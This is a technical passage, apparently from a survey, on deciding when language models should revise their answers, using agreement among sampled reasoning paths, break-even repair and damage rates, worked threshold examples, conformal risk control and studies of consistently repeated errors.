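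In the main test of 1,989 questions, disagreement attributed to a specialist lowered accuracy for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. All five changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, but the ratio between the two rates was too low to make up for the correct answers lost. In a smaller test of newer models, only Claude-Opus-4.8 exceeded the break-even ratio. A system that shows a model rival answers, as PACER does, should therefore leave out labels that make one source sound more authoritative, and should measure how often the model gives up a correct answer.

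### Tasks where a second look helps

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the benefit of self-correction depends on whether the model can check its answer. Their clearest case is SAT, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. There is no comparable way to check answers on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from which they used the multiple-choice ones.

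The repair and damage rates below follow from the outcomes they report:

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT repair / damage | HLE accuracy | HLE repair / damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% / 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% / 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% / 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% / 63% |
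| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% / 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% / 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% / 27% |

On SAT, revision repaired at least half of the errors and did almost no damage. On HLE, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers, yet accuracy still rose because few answers were right before revision. Revision on HLE looks more like swapping one guess for another than finding mistakes. Only two of the five HLE gains were statistically significant.

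Results varied widely across the 23 kinds of reasoning task in another benchmark, BBEH. Averaged over the five models, revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and 12.7 on arithmetic with times, but lowered it by 4.3 on film recommendations and 3.4 on spotting sarcasm. Gains tended to be larger on tasks that two AI judges rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). They also tended to be larger on tasks that required more reasoning (0.54), though accuracy on identifying geometric shapes, which was rated high for reasoning, fell by 2.1 points after revision.

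In the SAT experiment, the first prompt contained only a request for an assignment that satisfied every clause, while the revision prompt contained an instruction to go through the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt added no new information about the task, but its clearer instructions could still have produced part of the gain. They also did not compare revision with a vote over several samples. When a short program can check the answer, as with SAT, a system can revise only the answers that fail the check, without measuring agreement.

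Frequent changes do not reliably indicate that revision is making a model's answers worse. In the word-association game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns and its score fell, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed its clue in 85.0% and its score improved.

Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) asked three models to check their work on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 (66.4% accuracy) repaired 26.8% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku (70.4%) repaired 29.1%, and a DeepSeek model (94.0%) repaired 16.7%. Li suggests that weaker models make more arithmetic slips, while stronger ones tend to misread the problem or plan the solution badly.

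The difference could be chance, since the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors and repaired five of them. Either way, the break-even condition is a bigger obstacle for that model. If a system had revised all 500 answers, damaging six of the 470 right ones would have lowered accuracy. Li revised only wrong answers, so the experiment did not test whether revision would do that much damage.

### Predicting when revision will help

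*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* also tested learned gates, small classifiers that decide whether to revise a first response. The gates used features such as token probabilities, the model's confidence in its answer, the response's length and whether a program could read the answer. They did not use votes among samples, so the results are only indirect evidence about a consistency trigger.

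Gating revision worked best for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. Accuracy was 80.8% when every first answer was kept, 72.3% when every answer was revised, and 86.0% when only the answers selected by the gate were revised. Those selective revisions repaired 276 answers and damaged 106, and the gate saved 71% of the tokens that revising every answer would have used.

Other gates blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy substantially. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, but accuracy with the gate stayed at 56.1%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 66.6% to 77.8% with full revision, but only to 71.3% with its gate. A gate therefore has to beat both keeping every answer and revising every answer. The gates did so for 19 of 25 models on BoolQ, but for only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause, and often by less than a percentage point.

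The study calls these gate results exploratory and warns against relying on them. It has matched records of first and revised answers for only two of the 82 combinations. For many gates, the test questions may have overlapped with those used to train or tune the gate, which would make the gates look better than they are. In three cases where the gate is recorded as revising every answer, its accuracy doesn't match that of revising every answer, though the two should be identical.

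Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a model's confidence predicts which errors it can fix. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 factual questions, state its confidence, judge whether each answer was right, and then answer again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, so unaided revision can help with factual recall even without written reasoning.

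The model's stated confidence predicted fairly well which errors it would notice. But among wrong answers that it changed, neither stated confidence nor token probabilities predicted which new answers would be right. A classifier using the model's internal activations did somewhat better, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether agreement among samples better predicts which new answers will be right.

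## Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on how often the plurality answer is right at each level of agreement, and on how revision changes the answers at that level. The majority rule that Zhao and colleagues used doesn't account for either, so it is easy to apply without labelled data. A builder with labelled questions can do better by evaluating each vote count separately.

### The rule for one vote count

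Take all the plurality answers that received a given number of votes. Let *a* be the share that are right, and let *r* and *d* be the repair and damage rates for these answers. Revising one of them fixes an error with probability (1 − *a*) × *r* and spoils a right answer with probability *a* × *d*. The system should revise answers with that vote count if

(1 − *a*) × *r* − *h* × *a* × *d* > *c*.

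Here *h* is the loss from a harmful edit divided by the value of a repair. It is 1 if only accuracy matters, and higher if, for example, users have already seen the right answer and may act on the wrong one. *c* is the computing cost of one revision divided by the value of a repair. If a repair is worth $1 and a revision costs two cents, *c* is 0.02.

Solving for *a* gives the accuracy below which revision pays:

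*a* < (*r* − *c*)/(*r* + *h* × *d*).

With *h* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is the break-even condition from the previous section, applied to one vote count instead of the whole set.

The rule omits the cost of drawing the samples because that cost is the same wherever the threshold is set. In their cost formula for a cascade, Yue and colleagues add the costs of the cheaper model and of the decision for every question, and the cost of the stronger model only for questions that the cheaper one fails to settle. The first two costs still affect whether a trigger is worth having.

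### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a system samples five reasoning paths for each of 1,000 questions. Revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right answers wrong, regardless of how many paths agree on the answer.

| Votes for the plurality answer | Questions | Accuracy | Repaired if revised | Spoiled if revised | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 90% | 15 | 45 | −30 |
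| 4 | 200 | 75% | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | 60% | 18 | 9 | +9 |
| 2 | 100 | 40% | 18 | 4 | +14 |
| 1 | 50 | 20% | 12 | 1 | +11 |

If computing is free and a harmful edit counts the same as a repair, the break-even accuracy is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Revision therefore helps at one, two or three votes, makes no difference at four and does harm at five. Adding up the rows gives the result of each threshold:

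| System revises answers with | Edits | Unnecessary edits | Harmful edits | Missed errors | Accuracy | Repairs minus twice the harmful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote count (never revises) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 260 | 74.0% | 0 |
| Fewer than 2 votes | 50 | 10 | 1 | 220 | 75.1% | +10 |
| Fewer than 3 votes | 150 | 50 | 5 | 160 | 76.5% | +20 |
| Fewer than 4 votes | 300 | 140 | 14 | 100 | 77.4% | +20 |
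| Fewer than 5 votes | 500 | 290 | 29 | 50 | 77.4% | +5 |
| Any vote count (always revises) | 1,000 | 740 | 74 | 0 | 74.4% | −70 |

Thresholds of 4 and 5 give the same accuracy, but a threshold of 5 requires 200 more revisions, 150 of them unnecessary, so 4 is better if saving computation matters at all. Revising the 150 answers with three votes gains only nine right answers, or about one for every 17 revisions. If a right answer isn't worth that much computation, the best threshold drops to 3.

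The last column counts each harmful edit double. This lowers the break-even accuracy from 75% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, which is the accuracy at three votes. Thresholds of 3 and 4 now score the same, but 3 uses less compute. The majority rule is therefore the best choice in this example for someone who weighs a harmful edit twice as heavily as a repair, but its threshold is slightly too low for someone who only wants to maximize the number of correct answers.

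A builder needs the accuracy at each vote count, because an average can hide the counts where revision doesn't help. Revising every answer raises accuracy from 74.0% to 74.4%, so a builder who compared only "always" with "never" would revise everything, including the unanimous answers, where revision spoils three times as many as it corrects. Answers with fewer than five votes are right 58% of the time on average, well below the break-even point, but revising the ones with four votes gains nothing.

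Real repair and damage rates probably differ between vote counts, since an answer that few paths share may be easier to change. If revision spoiled half of the right answers that had two votes, it would lose 20 and repair 18. The system would then do best to accept answers with two votes and revise those with three, which no single threshold can do. Such a pattern could be due to chance, so a builder should check it on new questions before relying on it.

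Even 1,000 labelled questions leave a lot of uncertainty. The gain of nine answers at three votes is the difference between 18 repairs and nine harmful edits, and its standard error is about five. The net change of zero at four votes has a standard error of about 5.5, so the true effect could be several answers in either direction. Only the loss of 30 at five votes, with a standard error of about eight, is clear. This data is enough to be confident that unanimous answers should be left alone, but not that four is a better threshold than three.

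### Questions with few possible answers

The majority rule never triggers a revision on a yes/no question if all the answers are readable. However many paths the system samples, one option always has at least half the votes, and a tie counts as passing.

With more answer options, the rule can trigger a revision, but it may still accept a guess. The table below shows how often five paths would pass each threshold if the model picked every answer uniformly at random.

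| Possible answers | At least 3 of 5 match | At least 4 of 5 match | All 5 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37.5% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 41.4% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

A model that does not know the answer usually leans towards one option, so real guesses will pass more often than this. The table still shows that three matching votes mean much less on a yes/no question than on a question with many possible answers.

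Researchers have responded by raising the threshold. On Fever, which has three labels, Li and colleagues required four matching answers out of five, because three matched almost every time. Xu and colleagues cite this choice to support their stricter rule, which requires all five answers to match when the question has a fixed list of answers. They write this threshold as 4.5, and use 2.5 for numbers and free text. They chose fixed thresholds because a system answering a single user's question may have no labelled data to tune on, but can usually tell whether the question has a fixed list of answers.

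To support the higher threshold, the paper compares thresholds of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on three datasets. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning, the scores are 8.9%, 44.9% and 57.5%. The score at 2.5 is above zero presumably because some responses had no readable answer. Scores on Fever and a set of multiple-choice physics questions rise in the same way.

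One problem with this comparison is that the table appears to mix methods. Its scores are labelled as accuracy, but those at 4.5 match the F1 scores that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for PDS, their method that also compares the rationales. The vote count's F1 scores at 4.5 are 54.3% on StrategyQA, 49.1% on Fever and 56.5% on physics. These are still well above the scores at 3.5, so the ranking probably holds.

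The larger problem is that F1 does not measure whether revision would help. On StrategyQA, 399 of the 1,000 plurality answers were wrong, so a system that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 57.0%, higher than the vote count scores at any of the three thresholds. On Fever, flagging every answer would score 61.2%. If F1 were the goal, the best threshold on both sets would be so high that every answer was flagged.

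The rule for one vote count is more informative. The precision and recall that Xu and colleagues report for StrategyQA imply that 240 of the 478 answers with split votes (50%) were right, compared with 361 of the 522 unanimous answers (69%). If a harmful edit counts the same as a repair and we ignore computation, revising the split-vote answers raises accuracy when the repair rate is higher than the damage rate. Revising the unanimous answers raises accuracy when the repair rate is more than 2.2 times the damage rate.

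Requiring unanimity is therefore the best policy only if the ratio of the two rates is between about 1 and 2.2. Below that range, the system should accept every answer, and above it, revise every answer. Agreement separated right from wrong answers so weakly on this task that the trigger would be useful only for a narrow range of revision methods.

### Comparing thresholds on labelled questions

A builder can compare thresholds by sampling all the paths for a set of labelled questions, revising every plurality answer, including the unanimous ones, and recording whether each answer was right before and after revision. The builder can then work out the result of any threshold by counting, as in the worked example. This uses more computation than the finished system would, but the builder only has to do it once.

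The threshold that does best on these questions will partly fit their quirks, so its score on them will tend to be too high. Testing it on a separate set of questions gives a fairer estimate.

Yue and colleagues varied the threshold of their cascade from 0.4 to 1 and plotted accuracy against cost. A builder can use such a curve to find the highest threshold that fits a fixed budget. In the worked example, that threshold is 3 for a budget of 150 revisions per 1,000 questions and 4 for a budget of 300.

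In the versions that mixed written reasoning with programs, accuracy levelled off at high thresholds, so sending more questions to GPT-4 mainly added cost. Accuracy can fall at high thresholds when revision turns more correct answers into wrong ones, as in the test by Zhao and colleagues. A threshold found for one kind of revision may therefore be wrong for another, even if the samples come from the same model.

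### Setting a limit on accepted errors

Conformal risk control uses labelled data to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to sampled reasoning paths. The system either returns the most common answer or abstains. The error rate is the share of all questions, including those on which it abstains, for which the system returns a wrong answer.

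For a target error rate *α* and *n* labelled questions, the procedure is:

1. Sample the paths for every labelled question and find the leading answer's share of the vote.
2. For each possible threshold, count the questions where this share is above the threshold and the answer is wrong.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the count, divided by *n*, is at most *α* − (1 − *α*)/*n*.
4. On new questions, answer if the vote share is above the threshold, and abstain otherwise.

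With 200 labelled questions and a target of 10%, the limit in step 3 is 9.55%, which allows 19 errors. The limit is slightly below the target to allow for an error on the next question, which would make 20 errors among 201 questions, still just under 10%. If the next question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the errors, so the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 10%.

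This argument does not depend on how the model makes mistakes or how well agreement predicts correctness. If agreement is uninformative, the limit still holds, but the system abstains more often. The system abstains on every question if the labelled set has fewer than 1/*α* − 1 questions, which is 9 for a target of 10%, 19 for 5% and 49 for 2%.

The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of labelled questions, so the actual error rate with any one set may exceed the target. When Gu and colleagues repeated the procedure on GSM8K with different random sets and a 10% target, the actual error rate had a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points with 50 labelled questions, 2.3 with 200 and 1.1 with 500. A builder who needs a firm limit should therefore use several hundred labelled questions or set the target below the required rate.

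The test used 16 paths and 200 labelled questions. One version used plain votes. Another weighted each path's vote using a score from a reward model, a separate model trained to judge the quality of responses. The table shows the share of questions each version answered and its accuracy on those questions.

| Test set and model | Plain vote on all questions | Target error rate | Plain votes: answered, accuracy | Weighted votes: answered, accuracy |
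|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.3% | 10% | 84%, 89.6% | 95%, 90.1% |
| | | 5% | 65%, 94.2% | 80%, 94.9% |
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 10% | 50%, 84.4% | 55%, 83.2% |
| | | 5% | 39%, 90.1% | 45%, 90.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 70.8% | 10% | 37%, 81.6% | 53%, 81.6% |
| | | 5% | none | 13%, 83.2% |

Averaged over the random sets, the error rates were close to the targets. In the comparison of the two versions, the average error rate exceeded the target by at most 0.7 points with weighted votes and never with plain votes.

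Most of the gain in accuracy came from abstaining. The weights mainly let the system answer more questions, partly because they produce finer differences in vote share. A plain vote over 16 paths has at most 16 possible shares (five paths give at most five), and the threshold often has to be set well within the limit because the next step down would exceed it.

Gu and colleagues also derive a formula for how much abstaining improves accuracy. Let *p* be the accuracy of the vote on all questions and *Y* the share of questions that the system answers. Let Δ be the share of right answers above the threshold minus the share of wrong answers above it. The accuracy on answered questions exceeds *p* by

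*p* × (1 − *p*) × Δ/*Y*.

In the worked example, a threshold of 4 accepts 81% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones, so Δ is about 0.43. The system accepts 70% of the questions, and its accuracy on those is 85.7%, which is 11.7 points above the overall 74.0%. If the threshold accepted right and wrong answers equally often, Δ would be zero and abstaining would not improve accuracy. The gap was small on HotpotQA, which is worrying for a trigger designed for factual questions. However, the HotpotQA prompts included the relevant passages, so the results may differ when the model answers from memory.

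A fixed threshold does not keep the error rate constant across models and datasets. When Gu and colleagues required an answer to win more than half of the weighted vote in every setting, the share of questions answered wrongly ranged from 4.3% to 9.6% across combinations of model and dataset. It exceeded 5% in every random split for all but one combination.

### Errors in the labels

Choosing a reliable threshold from labelled data depends on accurate grading. When Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 1,300 MATH problems, there were 35 where all 16 paths agreed on an answer that the grading program rejected. No threshold can filter out such answers. A random set of 200 problems contains about five of them, but a 2% error target allows only three errors, so the system usually abstained on everything. At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct but written in a different form from the answer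 key, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25.

Misreading the answers can have an even larger effect. Some Qwen3 responses ended with a formatting tag that the program kept as part of the answer, so correct answers didn't match the key. Removing the tag raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B's vote on GSM8K from 73.0% to 90.8%. Most of the published results use the uncorrected program, though the correction changes the GSM8K and MATH-Hard votes in the table above by half a point or less.

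Such grading errors make the model look less accurate than it is, so a builder would set the revision threshold too high and send right answers to revision. The unanimous answers that the program marked as wrong are worth reading before setting a threshold, since there are usually few of them and they affect the result most.

Unfinished responses can also distort the vote. On MATH, Qwen3-1.7B often reached its 4,096-token limit before giving an answer, and the program then took the last number in the response. At a 10% target, 37% of the wrong answers the system returned were ones where most of the supporting paths had been cut off and happened to end on the same number. Treating cut-off paths as unreadable avoids this, and a longer token limit may help more on these questions than any revision.

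### Why the limit does not cover harmful edits

Gu and colleagues' method limits how many wrong answers the system accepts. The system abstains on questions below the threshold, so those questions cannot add errors. A revision system answers them, so the limit does not apply to it.

In the worked example, a target of 10% allows 99 missed errors among 1,000 questions. Accepting answers with four votes would miss 100 errors, so the system has to require five votes. It then misses 50 errors and sends 500 answers to revision. If the damage rate were 30% instead of 10%, revision would repair 63 wrong answers and spoil 87 correct ones. Accuracy would fall from 74.0% to 71.6%, leaving 28.4% of the final answers wrong even though the system met its 10% target for accepted errors.

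The same method could limit harmful edits instead, though Gu and colleagues did not test this. The method works for any error count that can only fall as the threshold moves in one direction. Missed errors fall as the threshold rises, and harmful edits fall as it drops. A builder could have the model revise its reasoning on all the labelled questions, then choose the highest threshold that keeps harmful edits below a limit.

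The two limits may conflict. At the original damage rate of 10%, a 2% limit on harmful edits allows 19 harmful edits in 1,000 questions. A threshold of 4 causes 14 and a threshold of 5 causes 29, so the highest allowed threshold is 4. But the 10% limit on missed errors requires a threshold of 5, so no threshold meets both limits. The builder would need a better revision method, a more informative agreement score or a looser limit. This method cannot directly control the total number of wrong final answers, because that number can go up or down as the threshold rises.

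### Other conformal methods

Other conformal methods produce a set of possible answers instead of a threshold on agreement. Mouzouni ranks the sampled answers by votes, then uses labelled questions to find how many of the top answers the set must contain to include an acceptable one at the chosen rate. This number is the same for every question, so it measures the system's overall reliability and does not show which questions need revision.

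The method also flags questions when the right answer may be missing from the samples, but this flag would make a poor trigger for revision. If the system has to keep two answers, it flags every unanimous question, whether the answer is right or wrong, because the samples contain only one answer. It doesn't flag a 3-2 split, which contains two.

In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds and give a probability for each option. The system averages these probabilities and keeps every option above a cutoff chosen from labelled data. It acts if exactly one option remains and otherwise asks a person. With a 5% error target, the remaining options should include the right one at least 95% of the time. That rate covers all questions, including those where several options remain, so the answers the system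 acts on may be right less than 95% of the time.

The guarantee also applies only if the builder chooses the round in advance, and each round needs its own cutoff. It does not cover a system that stops at the first round with only one option left. Sampling or revising until the answers agree has the same problem, because a threshold calibrated for a fixed number of paths or rounds does not account for the extra chances to reach agreement.

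Wang, Xie and their co-workers also tuned simple cutoffs on the highest probability and on entropy, which caught about as many errors as the conformal method. A builder who mainly wants good average results may therefore do just as well by comparing thresholds on labelled questions. Conformal methods make more sense when someone needs a stated limit on one kind of error.

### When to set the threshold again

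When the system changes, how much a builder has to measure again depends on whether the change affected the agreement scores, the effects of revision or the costs.

If only the penalty for a harmful edit or the cost of computing changes, the builder can apply the rule to the existing data with new values of *h* and *c*. If the revision method, search engine or revision prompt changes, the builder has to measure the repair and damage rates again. The accuracy at each vote count stays the same, so the builder can reuse the samples and rerun only the revisions.

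A new model, prompt, temperature or way of matching answers can change how often right and wrong answers agree, so the builder has to draw new samples, even for a new version of the same model. Changing the number of paths also matters, even if the threshold stays at the same percentage. A wrong answer that the model gives 40% of the time reaches 60% of the votes in about 32% of draws with five paths, but in only about 6% with 20.

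The mix of questions can change even when the system stays the same. Gu and colleagues set thresholds on GSM8K and applied them to the harder MATH problems, and vice versa. For two of the three models, the GSM8K threshold let through errors on MATH at several times the target rate. The MATH threshold made the system abstain more than necessary on GSM8K. The third model, whose accuracy was similar on both sets, stayed close to the target error rate.

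The change arose partly because the new questions were harder and partly because the relation between vote share and correctness differed between the two sets. In several cases the second cause had the larger effect, so a builder cannot correct the threshold just by estimating how much harder the new questions are.

In these tests, 25 labelled questions from the new set were enough to restore the limit on accepted errors in every case, though the system answered fewer questions than it could have with more data. Setting a revision threshold needs more labelled questions, because the builder also has to estimate the repair and damage rates. If 25 questions include ten wrong answers, a repair rate of 30% means three repairs, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate by ten percentage points.

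## Wrong answers on which the samples agree

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sampled path, agreement alone cannot distinguish it from a unanimous right answer.

### Why no threshold helps

With five paths, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers requires all five to agree, and a unanimous wrong answer meets it. The only way to send that answer to revision is to revise every answer, including all the unanimous right ones. In the worked example from the previous section, 50 of the 500 unanimous answers were wrong, and revising all 500 corrected 15 wrong answers but made 45 right answers wrong.

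Drawing more paths exposes some of these errors. If a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, five paths all agree on it in 33% of draws, but 15 paths do so in only 3.5%. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, 15 paths still all agree on it in 86% of draws. Requiring 15 matching answers would also send many more right answers to revision. If the model gives a right answer 95% of the time, all 15 paths would agree on it in only 46% of draws.

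### Errors that survive 15 more samples

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer to each question at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, judged by mutual entailment, and an inconsistent error otherwise. Because the definition depends on these settings, some of the self-consistent errors would probably have counted as inconsistent at a higher temperature.

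Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ), but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A consistency trigger would therefore miss a greater share of the larger models' errors. All nine are older models that do not reason at length by default, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

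Tan and colleagues also used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well several methods detect each kind of error. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing.

Suppose two right answers have five and four votes, and two wrong answers have five and two. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The right answer has more votes in two pairs, ties in one and has fewer in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

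The results for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ were:

| Detection method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (spread of ten samples grouped by meaning) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

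A score near or below chance follows almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer is unanimous, a unanimous right answer ties with the wrong ones, and a right answer with a split vote ranks below them. If 92% of right answers are unanimous, the AUROC of a vote count is therefore 0.46. The other three methods do not count votes, so their drops are more informative and suggest that these errors also look more like right answers inside the model.

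### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Tan and colleagues do not determine what causes these errors. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot show whether reasoning contributes, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same weights. The study collected 74,944 samples, eight per problem, at temperature 0.6. Half came from the two Qwen3 models and the rest from four other models included for comparison.

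Althoubi measured how often wrong answers match with a collision index. This is the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random from those a model gave to one problem, are the same. If *n* samples are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where the sum covers all the different wrong answers.

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong. If four of the six give the same answer and the other two each give a different one, the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if all six differed. Althoubi averaged the index over all problems with at least two wrong samples.

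| Problem set | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME (contest math) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (contest math) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, four options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, ten options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. This could be because the models solved more problems with reasoning on, so the remaining errors came from harder problems, where wrong answers might match more often anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

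The size of the effect is uncertain. The confidence interval excluded zero in only six of the ten original comparisons and three of the nine restricted ones. The ten comparisons involve just two models, both from the same family. The main evidence for an effect is that every difference has the same sign.

### Fewer errors overall

Models are also wrong less often when they reason. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell in all ten comparisons, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The smallest reduction was on GPQA Diamond with the 8B model, from 47.0% to 33.9%. That is a relative fall of 28%, while the collision index rose by 19%. The two figures cover slightly different sets of problems, but they suggest that reasoning reduces the number of matching errors while increasing their share of the remaining errors.

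Agreement also remained a good way to rank answers overall. With reasoning on, its AUROC was 0.92 for the 8B model and 0.94 for the 32B model on MATH-500, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other four sets combined. With reasoning off, it was higher in all four cases (0.95, 0.96, 0.87 and 0.89). Agreement can miss every unanimous error and still have a high AUROC over all answers, as long as most of the other wrong answers have split votes.

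Agreement did worse on GPQA Diamond, where its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across the models and modes. Lucky guesses explain part of this. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. If it solved some questions and guessed at random on the rest, it solved only about 18%, and more than half of its right answers were guesses. Althoubi calculates that under this assumption no signal from the model's own output could have an AUROC above 0.735, and agreement's was 0.605.

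A confidence score that ranks answers well for one family of models can give misleading values for another. Althoubi combined agreement with five other signals into one score, fitted it on one family and applied it to another. In five of six such transfers, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86, close to that of scores fitted on the family being tested. But on Olmo-3 models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 34 percentage points for a score fitted on Gemma-3 models, compared with 10 for one fitted on Olmo-3. A threshold chosen on another model could therefore accept far more errors than intended.

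### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases and in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

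Agreement was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which in the same comparison was wrong in 48% of all cases and 36% of those with high agreement. When other students asked GPT-4.1-mini to reason in writing, it was wrong in 28% of high-agreement cases, compared with 39% without reasoning.

The data have some weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which model versions they used, and some answers in the key appear to be wrong. Ding repeated the test on 48 questions with known model versions and found the same pattern. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each got 48% right, but GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on 81% of questions and GPT-4.1-mini on only 63%.

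Many of the errors recurred across students. On 28% of the questions, every student who ran GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement with no more than 30% of the samples right. Only two or three students ran each question on average, but this still suggests that new prompts and new samples often fail to expose such an error.

On multiple-choice questions, samples may also agree because the model tends to choose options in certain positions. Ding put the options of 48 questions into two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each. GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did for 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there.

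GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% after the shuffle, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The confidence intervals for GPT-4.1-mini overlap, so its drop may be due to chance. A preference for certain positions does not readily explain the drop, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. The unstable choices are better evidence that position affected agreement.

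### Outdated facts

Samples can also agree because the model learned a fact that has since changed. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* tests this with MQuAKE-CF-3k, a set of 3,000 multi-step questions that depend on altered facts, which stand in for real changes after a model's training. In one question, the altered fact is that Maurice Maeterlinck wrote *Harry Potter*.

A trigger based on self-consistency fired on 37% of these questions, while the paper's own method, EditCoT, fired on 95%. For each step of the rationale, EditCoT searches a store of new facts, then asks the model whether the fact it finds contradicts the reasoning. This works even when all the samples agree, because it compares the rationale with outside information instead of with other samples.

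Every question in the set depends on at least one altered fact, so a system that revised everything would score 100%. The comparison therefore does not show how often either trigger would fire unnecessarily. EditCoT did so in one published failure. The question was which sport is associated with the employer of John Farrell, a baseball manager. In the altered facts, his employer was the football club FC Groningen, and the first edit correctly changed the answer to football. The search then returned a fact about another club, the model wrongly saw a conflict, and a second edit changed the answer to baseball. Manual inspection found such failures in about one or two of 200 cases.

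For questions about things that change, such as who holds an office or what a law requires, it makes sense to look up the facts even when the samples agree. This requires a search for every such question, but relying on the trigger would mean no search in many of the cases that need one.

### Asking a second model

Samples from one model repeat its mistakes, but another model may not make them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A single answer from Llama would match Qwen's error somewhat more often, because the 9.6% excludes questions on which Llama gives the same wrong answer only some of the time.

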